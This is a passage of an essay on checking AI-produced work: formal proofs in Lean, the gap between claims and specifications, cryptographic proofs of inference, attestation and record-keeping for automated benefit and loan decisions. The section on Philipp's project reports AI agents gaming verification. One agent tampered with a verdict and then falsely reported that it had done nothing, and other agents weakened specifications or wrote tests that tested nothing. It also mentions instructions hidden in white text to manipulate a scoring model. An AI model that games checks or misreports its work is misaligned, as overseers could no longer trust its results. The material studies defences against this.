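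The claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every whole number n from 0 upwards can be proved by induction. For n = 0 the expression is 0, which 6 divides. Moving from n to n + 1 adds 3n(n + 1), which 6 also divides because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. So the claim holds for 1, then for 2, and so on. A human reader would accept the remark about neighbouring numbers without proof, but in Lean somebody has to prove it or cite a proof from Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Lean accepts the theorem only when every such step has been proved.

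The trusted base of a check consists of the people, code and assumptions that must be right for its result to be reliable. The proof assistant Lean is designed to keep this base small. Other programs can make mistakes while searching for a proof, because Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, must still accept the result. Authors can leave a gap with a placeholder or add their own axioms, so careful users also have Lean list everything that a finished theorem depends on. Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reduces the reviewer's job to asking whether the proof passed the check and whether the statement is the intended one.

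Hickey tried to work this way. In five weeks he directed a handful of AI agents that produced a body of formal mathematics, a compiler and the design of a small processor, and he reviewed none of the proofs. Over two weeks of the mathematics, the agents' log of caught errors reached number 256. These included stale citations and claims that went beyond what anyone had measured, but no incorrect proof got into the record. Hickey is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't suggest that others would do as well. The kernel also didn't cover everything. In the chip design he first submitted, 288 of the 902 flip-flops, the cells that each store one bit, came from kernel-checked work, and agents had written the hardware code for the rest.

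The biggest case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the help of the company's model Claude and published some 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November 2026. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), dozens of people recompiled the files without finding an error. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems rest on Lean's three standard axioms, and two other checking programs, one of them a kernel written in a different programming language, also accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the statement Alpöge proved is identical to Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which removes the suspicion that someone had altered the statement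 to fit the proof.

A day later the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for each of seven Millennium Prize problems, still listed this one as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Checking can also find errors in human work. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a Lean proof of a theorem behind a landmark result in quantum complexity theory. The proof took 63 days and 126,367 lines. The work revealed side conditions and intermediate error bounds in the published human proof that needed correcting.

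### What the Yang–Mills committee checked

Yang–Mills theory is the set of equations physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Its predictions are very accurate, but nobody had shown that the quantum version makes complete mathematical sense without approximations. *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem* (Douglas, 2004) describes the Millennium problem as proving that the theory exists in four dimensions and has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles.

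On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the existence part. According to the company's dates, quoted in the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, the model had a proof in ordinary mathematical prose on 9 September, and the Lean version was ready on 16 October. The prose proof is 1,147 pages long, and the Lean code is about a million lines. OpenAI gave both to five physicists, including Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the official description of the problem with Edward Witten.

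*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explained in early November that the committee was checking whether the definitions and the problem statement in the Lean code matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. The committee had not set out to follow the argument. On 10 November the members declared themselves satisfied. They also said of the prose proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. So five leading experts vouched for a result without claiming to fully understand its derivation, which is consistent with the argument that people can do so by checking the result.

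A later statement from the committee complicates that argument. Douglas and colleagues wrote on 25 November that for such a problem the computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard part is establishing whether the theorem proved is the one announced. Lean accepted the formal theorem that OpenAI first offered, but it was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission then passed.

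This did not end the dispute. Peter Woit, who writes a blog on mathematical physics at Columbia University, pointed out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem text excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution. A compactness argument shows that a series of approximations must close in on at least one limit, without showing what that limit is like. For instance, an endless sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 must cluster somewhere, but knowing this doesn't tell anyone where. The text makes an exception for proofs that also establish properties of the limit, and Woit thinks OpenAI has not done enough to qualify. The committee judged that the model had met the existence requirement, and Jaffe's membership gives that judgment some weight because he helped write the clause. But the disagreement is about how to interpret the clause, so running the kernel again would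 not settle it.

The committee also found that the submission doesn't properly credit the earlier work it builds on. Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed the main techniques in the 1980s, and Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the job by the 1990s. Credit was also an issue with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Scientific American reported that the AI used an approach Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on a related problem with Alpöge, accused OpenAI of pressing him not to credit his collaborator.

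Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reported that OpenAI says it wants no academic credit for what its models discover and has asked the outside groups to make sure earlier researchers get theirs. In the Yang–Mills case the outside group caught the omission, but only after people who knew the literature had gone looking. The kernel checks a proof without any information about where its ideas came from. Nobody therefore has to trust the proof's author, but a passing check also doesn't show whose ideas the proof uses.

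People also disagreed about the secrecy. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* observed, anyone can re-run a Lean proof instead of taking the company's word for the mathematics. But that requires the files to be public, and for Yang–Mills they were not public for the first two weeks, while the prose stayed private for a month. The committee defended a short delay, arguing that people should get the material together with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. Woit replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the delay had shielded a misleading announcement from anyone who might have challenged it. Both sides have a point, but during that month outsiders, like the cleaner, had to wait for an institution to tell them that the result was fine.

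### A theorem that proves too little

A specification states exactly what a result must satisfy. In mathematics, it is the formal statement of the theorem, which people can get wrong even if everything after it is correct.

Suppose a company sells software that splits numbers into factors, and promises a machine-checked proof that it always works. The formal statement says that for every whole number n, the software returns two whole numbers a and b such that a × b = n. The proof checker Lean accepts the proof. You type in 8,051, and the software returns 1 and 8,051, which satisfies the formal statement but doesn't help you factor the number.

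The proof is valid, since 1 × 8,051 is 8,051, but the specification omits the requirement that both numbers be greater than 1. A quick way to find the omission is to try a case where the theorem should fail. The number 8,053 is prime, so no software can split it, yet the theorem also holds for 8,053. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) recommend this kind of test in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*. They change one assumption or constant at a time and run the check again. If it still passes when it should fail, the assumption had no effect on the result.

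They distinguish the claim (what an author states in words), the artefact (what the computer runs) and the verdict. Lean closes the gap between artefact and verdict extremely well, but it does nothing about the gap between claim and artefact. In research, that second gap is often wider than in the factoring example because ordinary mathematical prose is ambiguous.

One of their test claims was that the largest value of x·e⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.36788. Their system identified that "0.37" could be exact or rounded and checked both readings. Lean proved that the exact reading is false and that the rounded one, a maximum between 0.365 and 0.375, is true. Only the person who made the claim can say which reading she meant. This was a demonstration on two short claims, and they haven't measured how often their method catches a mismatch in practice.

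Some translation errors come from Lean's conventions. Lean assigns the value 0 to the lower limit of an empty set of numbers, which ordinary mathematics leaves undefined, so an object that doesn't exist may look well defined. Using AI adds another problem. If a model is judged only on whether Lean accepts the file, it will keep revising its translation until Lean does, and it can succeed by proving a slightly different theorem. Eigner and colleagues cite a project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mostly on AI to check the meaning. The result contained many wrongly formalised statements. They also report a result by Bastounis and colleagues that no algorithm can always tell when a translation is unfaithful.

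For example, OpenAI published a paper and a Lean version of a Navier–Stokes proof that a smooth fluid, initially at rest, can develop a singularity in finite time. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean code does not match the proof in the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who only wants to know the answer can rely on the code, but a mathematician trying to learn from the paper can't assume that Lean has confirmed its argument.

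### Attacks on the specification

Nobody has shown that the errors so far were deliberate, but Philipp assumed that the AI agents writing the software might cheat to get a passing verdict. In his project, agents wrote all the proofs and code for a set of verified certificate checkers, and nearly all of the agents ran a single Claude model. A human stated what the checkers were for and reviewed the specifications. The system froze each specification after review so that the agents that had to meet it couldn't quietly make it easier.

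Philipp then tested these defences with planted defects. The verified checkers rejected all five false certificates, and the program that compares a piece of software with the question put to the solver withstood all 39 attacks. The ordinary code around them did much worse. It missed two of three forbidden edits to a frozen specification, all seven tests that tested nothing, and all three changes that could make a checker report the wrong verdict. In an earlier trial, one attacking agent had tampered with the verdict and then reported that it had created nothing. After repairs, the defences stopped every defect on the list, though Philipp notes that this doesn't show they would stop the next variant.

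He also found that Sundance, a solver made by others, had ignored some of the commands in its input and produced a proof about a different problem. The verified checker correctly accepted the proof, because it was sound for that problem.

The most instructive weakness in Philipp's system is that the specification for one checker has no general requirement about when the checker must accept a certificate. It requires that whenever the checker accepts a certificate, the certificate's conclusion is true. A checker that rejected every certificate would satisfy this specification, and so would one with a hidden trigger for rejecting valid ones. Similarly, a benefits office could commission software with a proof that every payment it makes is lawful, and the software could still refuse honest claimants without contradicting the proof.

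Reading the specification carefully is the only defence against this, and it is hard to do. Separate agents reviewed another specification in the project in six rounds. They found faults in four rounds, while the automatic validator reported complete success every time. Philipp admits that agents built on the same model may also miss the same faults. This kind of checking still requires trust, but in the specification and its reviewers.

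### Tests

Most software comes with no proof. Developers test it by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. This is a much weaker check than a proof because it covers only the inputs they thought of.

One program in Philipp's project was meant to read certain questions correctly before a solver answered them. A reviewer put 18 deliberate faults into it, and 15 survived the tests that the agents had written. One of the dangerous faults made the program confuse "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The same mistake in the city's software would refuse every claimant who scores exactly 70, and tests with scores of 40 and 90 would not reveal it. It took 101 new tests to catch all 18 faults. Eigner and colleagues mention a similar finding about AI-written code. When researchers made the tests in a standard benchmark more thorough, a substantial share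 of the solutions previously counted as correct failed.

Tests can also reject correct work. If a test requires a letter to begin "Your claim" and a new program begins it "Your application", the program fails, although no claimant would be worse off. The test's author has unintentionally turned an incidental detail of the old program into a requirement.

How much this matters depends on what happens after a rejection. Philipp accepts that his checkers may reject a correct certificate, because this only leaves an answer missing and lets no false claim through. A mathematician whose proof fails can repair it and resubmit it the next morning, but the cleaner whose claim fails may lose his flat. A check that sometimes rejects correct results but never accepts false ones is therefore acceptable in mathematics but not in a benefits office.

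### Delegating without understanding

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the work people can safely hand to machines depends mainly on how easy it is to check. They compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on scarce human time. When both are low, people can delegate the task. They say this is why the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, whose output a person can check in seconds.

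If they are right, a user can often do without understanding. In *Faster-than-power-law decay of order parameter correlations in the two-dimensional RP$^2$ model* (2026), a physicist describes asking an AI a question about a model in statistical physics and getting back a proof, without supplying any scientific or mathematical insight. He did not want to publish something unverified, but the AI also produced a complete Lean version of the proof, so he had it write up the result. He takes no credit for the proof and says he cannot judge how much it differs from an earlier one on a related model.

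Catalini and colleagues offer a theoretical model, not a measurement, and their examples need a caveat. A person can tell in seconds whether she likes a picture, but she cannot tell that quickly whether a fluent answer about tax law is correct, only whether it looks right. They also warn that when work is cheap to automate and expensive to verify, firms have an incentive to use the output unchecked, and that having AI check AI creates false confidence because both may miss the same things. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 mathematics manuscripts at once, and Eigner and colleagues report that only about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean versions.

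In September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, objected to treating solved problems as the product of mathematics. They wrote in an open letter, quoted by Mint, that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. They complain that AI companies rush to announce solutions without taking time to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. They also fear that the chain through which mathematicians pass ideas to one another will break. They accept that AI could deepen mathematical study if people can understand and communicate what it finds.

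An engineer who only needs a theorem to hold may reasonably accept a certificate that it does, even if she cannot follow the proof. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) contrasts a certificate with a demonstration, which a patient reader can work through for herself. It traces the worry about relying on certificates to the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in the 1970s. Mathematicians have lived with such results ever since.

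But the engineer has a practical reason to care about the medallists' complaint, because somebody has to understand the subject to write and read the specification. In the Yang–Mills case, it took physicists with decades of experience to notice that the formal theorem was too weak. The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because mathematicians who understood it had already put its definition in Mathlib. Catalini and colleagues reach a similar worry from economics. They argue that people acquire expertise by doing routine work, so automating it shrinks the future supply of people able to verify anything. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) proposes a working compromise for physicists.

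*On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* suggests that researchers should check how well the formal statement matches the physical claim and work through enough of the key steps to understand how the proof works.

### Who writes the specification

If the city wanted a check of this quality for rent support, it could get one for part of the caseworker's job. Software could come with a proof that, for every possible claimant, it adds up the payslips correctly, applies the rent ceiling and pays what the rules require. The caseworker could then reject a miscalculated award with complete confidence, even if an AI had written the program and nobody could follow how it did so. She would have the kind of control that step 1 of the argument describes, without relying on the company's reputation.

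But somebody at the city first has to decide whether "income" means last month's pay or the average over a year. For a man whose hours vary, that choice may determine whether he gets anything, and the proof would work under either definition. He is unlikely to be present when officials make the choice, and he probably couldn't read the formal statement if he were.

Hickey partly addresses the difficulty of reading specifications by having his agents restate each one in simpler vocabulary, while the kernel checks that the restatement follows from what they proved. The restatement may therefore omit some of what the full theorem establishes, but it cannot add to it. A welfare lawyer could use such a restatement to find out which definition of income the software applies, and object to it before the first letter went out. She would still have to argue with the city about which definition is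 fair, since a proof assistant cannot settle that question, just as it cannot establish whether the cleaner's claim is honest.

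## Proving that the announced procedure was followed

A city can own software that has been proven correct and still run different software. Many places in the United States require officials to have voting software certified before an election, but Kroll, Huey and colleagues report in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that officials have often used newer, uncertified versions because they wanted a repair or an extra feature. Even if the office published its model, the cleaner, like a voter, couldn't tell whether that model had produced his 74 or somebody had typed the number in.

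Cryptographers can close this gap with a check showing that the office applied the procedure it had announced. The check reveals nothing about how the model works and doesn't establish that its answer is right.

### Procedural regularity

Kroll and his co-authors, who include computer scientists and lawyers, call the goal procedural regularity. It means that the decision-maker announces a set of rules and applies them consistently in each case. They link it to the American principle of due process, under which rules must be general and not made for one person. In their account it requires four things:

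- The decision-maker uses the same rule for every decision.
- It settles the rule, and records it reliably, before it knows whom the rule will affect.
- Anyone who has the rule and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the outcome controls any random choice.

Publishing a rule doesn't prove that it was followed, since the published rule may not be the one in use. Publication is also sometimes impossible, for instance when explaining a decision would expose other people's finances.

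Every year the US State Department draws lots for about 50,000 immigrant visas. If the program picks new random numbers each time it runs, a corrupt official can run it until a friend wins, and nobody can reproduce the draw, even with the full source code. Kroll and colleagues propose computing all the random numbers from one short starting value, the seed. The department would build the seed from a number it had committed to beforehand, a number from an outside source and one that the applicant chose. In one case of insider fraud, a court convicted an employee of an association of American state lotteries of installing software on the system that controlled the draw and using what he learned to buy winning tickets.

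### A loan under a sealed rule

"Locking in" a number or a rule means making a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The lender's software takes the file containing the rule, adds a long random key and computes a short fingerprint from the two. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the rule, and nobody can feasibly find a different file and key that produce the same fingerprint. The random key matters most when the rule is simple. Without it, an applicant who suspected a whole-number cut-off between 0 and 100 could compute all 101 fingerprints and find the match.

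A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Two friends could use such proofs to find out which of them is richer without either learning how much the other has.

Suppose the cleaner, without his rent support, applies for a loan. The lender's secret rule is to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 35 per cent of their income. On 1 March, before any applications arrive, the lender publishes a commitment to this rule in a newspaper. The cleaner applies on 10 April. He earns 1,800 a month and pays 700 of it on debts, which is about 39 per cent.

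His refusal letter comes with two more commitments, one to the data the lender used and one to the decision, and a proof that the rule sealed in March gives that decision when applied to those data. The lender sends him the keys to the data and the decision but not the key to the rule, so he never learns about the 35 per cent. An app on his phone opens the two new commitments and finds 1,800, 700 and "refuse". It then checks the proof and compares the March commitment with the one printed in the newspaper.

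The applicant now knows that the lender settled the rule before it saw his application, hasn't changed it since, and let no employee override it in his case. If his neighbour's letter refers to the same commitment, the lender applied the same rule to her. If he sues, the court can order the lender to open the March envelope, and the lender can't substitute a kinder rule. If the lender claims to have lost the key, the court may assume the worst about the contents.

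However, the proof doesn't show that the rule is fair. The sealed rule could turn down everyone of one sex born in a certain month and living in a certain postal district, a combination that can single out individuals. The proof also doesn't show that the data are correct. If a credit agency has recorded another man's debt under the cleaner's name, the lender can just as easily prove that it followed the rule, and the cleaner will find the mistake only because he can open the envelope with his data. Nor does the proof show that the 35 per cent limit has anything to do with who repays.

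The lender could still seal twenty rules in March and choose among them in April. To prevent this, applicants would need a public register that allows only one rule per type of loan, and someone would have to run it.

Kroll and colleagues note that a lender can also prove some properties of a rule without disclosing it, for example that a score would have been the same if the applicant's sex had been different. This is useful against crude discrimination, but a rule that ignores sex can still rely on something correlated with it. Somebody must also first decide which properties the lender has to prove, which is again the problem of writing the specification.

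### How a short proof covers a long calculation

The cleaner's phone can check the proof without repeating the lender's calculation. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a method on which many AI provers rely, called sumcheck. (A prover is a program that produces such proofs.)

Take the formula 1 + 2x + 3xy. A prover claims that its values add up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. Here the checker could simply add 1, 3, 1 and 6, but in a real model the sum may have billions of terms. So the exchange goes like this:

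1. The prover adds up the two cases for y and sends what is left, 2 + 7x. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 9, and sees that they make 11.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, for which 2 + 7x is 37. The prover must now show that the two cases for y add up to 37 when x is 5.
3. The prover sends 11 + 15y. The checker gets 11 and 26, which make 37, and picks a random y, say 4, which gives 71.
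4. The checker works out the original formula once, for x = 5 and y = 4, and also gets 71.

A prover that claimed 12 would have to send a straight line different from the correct one in step 1, and two different lines cross at most once. Unless the checker picked the x at which they cross, the error would carry over into the next round and the checker would detect it at the end. The checker picks x from billions of numbers, so a false claim has almost no chance of passing. A sum with a billion terms takes about thirty rounds.

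If the formula contains secret numbers, such as a model's parameters, the prover supplies the final value by opening its commitment at that one point. The prover can also make the proof zero-knowledge by masking its messages with random numbers so that they don't reveal the parameters.

### What it costs for a large model

Applying the 35 per cent rule takes one division and one comparison. A language model that reads the cleaner's whole file does billions of multiplications for every token (a word fragment that such models read or write), and the prover must account for all of them. AI chips also round intermediate results, and the final result can depend on the order in which they add numbers. Developers therefore replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers and fixes every rounding step, so that there is an exact computation to prove.

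Early systems handled image classifiers. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites one that proved a result from a model with 15 million parameters in 88 seconds. Later, zkLLM did the same for a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. In April 2026, Bicakci judged in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* that proofs required too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. FlashProve, from Anthropic and academic partners, and Sable (Solberg, 2026) have since made that judgment out of date. Both systems appeared in November 2026.

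| System | Parameters | Tokens covered | Proving time, one graphics processor | Proof size | Hides the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 seconds | under 0.2 MB | yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 17 billion active per token | 1,024 | about 9 seconds, averaged over a batch | 18.8 MB | yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | no |

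The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable. Checking a proof takes about 20 seconds on an ordinary processor for either of the new systems. Producing a proof still takes far more computing time than running the model. Solberg measured 41 to 50 times as much, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives 72 to 94 times as much for FlashProve.

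Few chatbot companies would accept the burden of proving every message, but an office making decisions about people's rent could do so more easily. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. If a benefits office refused 300 claims a day and each file fitted into that length, it could prove every refusal for about 19 dollars, on one graphics processor, in under eight hours. Proofs for a small scoring model would cost even less. An office that calls such proofs too expensive should have to show how it calculated the cost.

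The restrictions are more serious than the price. Each of Sable's proofs leaks a little about the model, and after about 19,000 of them, or nine weeks at 300 a day, someone could reconstruct its parameters. For now, Sable suits models whose parameters are already public, or auditors whom the owner trusts. FlashProve hides the parameters but handles only short texts. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it also can't cover replies in which the model chooses words at random, as chatbots normally do. Solberg points out that FlashProve also accepts a reply that somebody has cut short, so a refusal letter might be missing its paragraph about appeals.

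The whole-number version is also a slightly different model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the version that FlashProve proves, and none matched that version's top-ranked token at every position. Sable's whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model has the same top-ranked next token as the original about 86 per cent of the time. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so the loss may be tolerable. But a city that tested the original and then switched to the provable version would be using a model it hadn't tested.

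Proofs can also help with testing. Xia and colleagues describe a system that lets a developer prove that a sealed model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses. With such a proof and one for each refusal, the city could show that the same model did well in last year's trial and scored the cleaner. The auditor would still have to think of checking whether the trial included enough people with irregular hours.

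### Trusting the chip instead

Remote attestation gives much of the same assurance with much less computation, but it requires trusting the hardware. Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area of memory that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. When the program starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of everything it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the approved one. The checker also sends a fresh random number for the processor to sign, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.

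Bicakci applies this to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant proposals. The agency wants to keep its scoring guide secret, because applicants would otherwise write for the guide instead of doing good science. The applicants want to know that the agency used the guide it had adopted. In his design, the agency publishes fingerprints of the approved model, guide and instructions in a log that it can't secretly edit. For each proposal, the protected program signs a bundle containing the model's output, a timestamp, and fingerprints of the original file, the text the model read and the output. An appeal board can use the bundle to detect a swapped model or a score changed afterwards. A human panel makes the funding decision.

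The agency's software first removes everything in a proposal that a human reader wouldn't see, because applicants may hide instructions to the model, for instance in white text on a white page. This step happens outside the protected area, and a fault in it could remove part of an honest application. The software logs fingerprints of the file before and after the removal, and an auditor can repeat the removal, but the auditor has to rely on that log.

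Bicakci presents a design but does not measure how it performs. He notes that a badly trained model will produce bad scores even if attestation confirms that it was applied consistently. Users also have to trust the chip maker, its firmware and the service that checks the signatures. He would prefer an independent body to keep the list of approved fingerprints, since an agency that keeps its own list can approve whatever it likes.

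A customer can also have several providers run the same calculation and compare the results, which works if at least one of them is honest. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that gives up some cryptographic assurance for speed, taking milliseconds on a model for which zkLLM needed more than six minutes. This check may be enough to catch a company that regularly substitutes a cheaper model, but someone contesting one refusal has more use for a method that is reliable in a single case.

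### Records at every stage

All of these methods cover the step where the software turns an input into an output. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) argue in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that this is often the wrong place to look, because problems with a decision frequently start outside the model, in an organisation's purpose for using it or in the assumptions of the people who designed and operate it. They base their approach on English administrative law, in which judges review how a public body reached a decision, from before the decision through to its effects.

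They call the corresponding property of an automated process reviewability. An organisation achieves it by keeping suitable records of how it commissioned a system, chose the training data and tested the system, and of individual decisions, their consequences and any later investigation. In the benefits office, these records would include the minutes of the meeting that set the cut-off at 70, the results of last year's trial broken down by type of income, and a log of how long the caseworker had the cleaner's file open, none of which is contained in a proof about the model's arithmetic.

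Cobbe and colleagues also identify opacity that comes from poor record-keeping rather than secrecy or complexity. The people running a system may not think to keep records because they don't realise that a court or regulator will want them. The paper warns against overwhelming a tribunal with documents, too. What to record depends on who will ask. An auditor needs error rates, while a tribunal hearing one appeal needs to know what happened in that case.

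An office can write or alter records after the fact, which it can't do with published commitments, so the two work better together. If the office published a commitment to each document on the day it was written, a tribunal could later confirm that it was reading the original minutes. The office would need to publish only a fingerprint of the document and a date. This would not guarantee that the minutes were truthful when written.

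Secrecy can still defeat either approach if no forum has the power to order disclosure. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who couldn't find out how an automated system had calculated a rent subsidy, because the system belonged to a third party and counted as protected intellectual property. A commitment would have helped that applicant only if a court had been willing to order the owner to disclose the information it had committed to.

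If the cleaner's tribunal has that power, it no longer has to rely on the city's account of which model ran, which payslips it processed, or who approved the cut-off. It can then consider whether a man with two employers and changing hours should lose his rent support under that rule. Even if the evidence proves beyond doubt that the office followed its procedure, the tribunal can still find that the procedure was unlawful or that the refusal was wrong.

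## Is a good record enough, or are reasons owed?

Suppose the tribunal now knows for certain which model scored the cleaner, on which payslips and against which cut-off. It still has to decide whether the refusal was right, and the score of 74 hardly helps. Anyone can check a program's answer to 83 × 97 by doing the multiplication, but there is no comparable calculation for checking whether the cleaner should have scored 74.

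A caseworker can sometimes settle a claim about payslips by opening the file. But offices also use software for questions that can't be settled from a file, such as whether a loan applicant will repay over the next five years. If a lender's model forecasts a 30 per cent chance of default, one borrower's default or repayment doesn't show whether the forecast was good, because a good forecast means that about 30 in every 100 such borrowers should default.

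Some allocations have no later outcome to check them against. In 2020 the British government cancelled England's A-level exams because of the pandemic, and the exam regulator used a statistical model that adjusted pupils' grades to fit their schools' past results. The model lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades that teachers had proposed, and ministers abandoned it within days. It achieved its purpose of keeping the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years, but no one could check whether any one pupil deserved the grade, because the pupils never sat the exam.

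Other decisions depend on values even when the forecast is sound. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, describe software that warns doctors when a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous infection. Given the same warning, some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for the first symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects.

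Step 2 of the argument from checking is therefore false as it stands for forecasts, allocations and judgements of value, because people can't recognise a bad decision from the output. The argument's defenders usually appeal to the track record instead, since anyone with the data can check ten thousand forecasts even though nobody can check one.

### The case for trusting a record

Medicine is the best example for people who think a good record is enough. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies mood. Evidence that patients got better was enough. Convincing explanations have sometimes done harm. For decades surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would stop the cancer coming back, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

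Some ethicists conclude that hospitals should treat a model like a drug, testing it on a definite task against the best alternative, using it only for that task, and continuing to measure its performance. If an opaque model finds more tumours than a readable one, a rule favouring readable models means that some patients' tumours are missed.

The philosophical version of this view is reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't describe the process. A child who sees a bus coming is justified in believing it is coming, though she doesn't know how eyes work. Durán and Jongsma apply the idea to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. In their example, a program calculates chemotherapy doses, and staff are justified in trusting a given dose because the program usually gets doses right. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity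 in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) states that a person is justified in accepting a process's output for a task if and only if the process is reliable for that task. The justification is defeasible, meaning new information can overturn it.

Reliability here doesn't mean a high score last year. *Beyond transparency* (2025) adopts the definition that a reliable instrument would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases, if those cases came up. This is close to the tracking condition for meaningful human control, and it is similarly hard to establish. Durán and Jongsma list the evidence that bears on it:

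- Verification compares the program's answers with known solutions.
- Validation compares them with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis tests whether a result reflects the core of the model or is a by-product of how somebody simplified it.
- The history of the program's use includes its failures.
- Experts judge whether the results make sense.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on explanations in place of reliability. Suppose a hospital buys a second program that displays, as a coloured map or a decision tree, what the first one is doing. The staff then need a reason to believe the display is accurate, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. Durán and Jongsma therefore treat transparency as one more sign of reliability.

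### Human judges are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, add that critics of opaque software hold it to a standard that no human official meets. People who assess bail or loan applications rely heavily on hunches and first impressions. They are often mistaken about their own motives and readily make up reasons afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who says that a well-groomed young applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than a dishevelled one, which is the same fault that Kroll imagined in a lender's model.

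Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of automated decisions should work at the same level as everyday explanations of what people do. When Mary stays at home on a Saturday, her friends are satisfied to hear that she is saving for a house, and don't ask about her neurons. A House of Lords committee proposed that regulators be able to require more transparent AI in law, medicine and finance, even if it is somewhat less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues criticise this proposal because the people who now decide such cases can't provide that sort of transparency either. The demand for more transparent AI may rest partly on an illusion. According to Young (2022), the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suspect that people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe that they understand human decisions.

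In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, the philosopher Scott Hill accepts that people are opaque but denies that this settles the question. He argues that human opacity is fairly stable, similar from one person to the next, and long familiar to us. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them on different data for different ends, so they may discriminate in ways that nobody has learned to look for. Hill doesn't measure any of this, and part of his case rests on fears that AI could destroy humanity, which have little to do with rent support. His more modest point about unfamiliar discrimination still holds. If a city replaces fifty caseworkers with one model, an odd pattern in that model affects every claimant, whereas a caseworker's hunches affected only the claimants that caseworker handled. A repeated error is easier to find, though, if someone looks for it.

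A better reply is that tribunals ask human officials for reasons and have never asked for a report on their brains. If the caseworker says that she refused the claim because the payslips didn't match the tenancy agreement, she may be wrong about her own motives, but she has given a ground that the tribunal can test. If the documents do match, her refusal fails, and if she pays the next claimant whose documents don't match, she has to explain why. A score of 74 gives the tribunal no ground to test and commits nobody to deciding later claims in the same way. Zerilli and colleagues could accept most of this, because they support a right to explanation and object only to requiring that it describe the system's inner workings.

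### What a success rate leaves out

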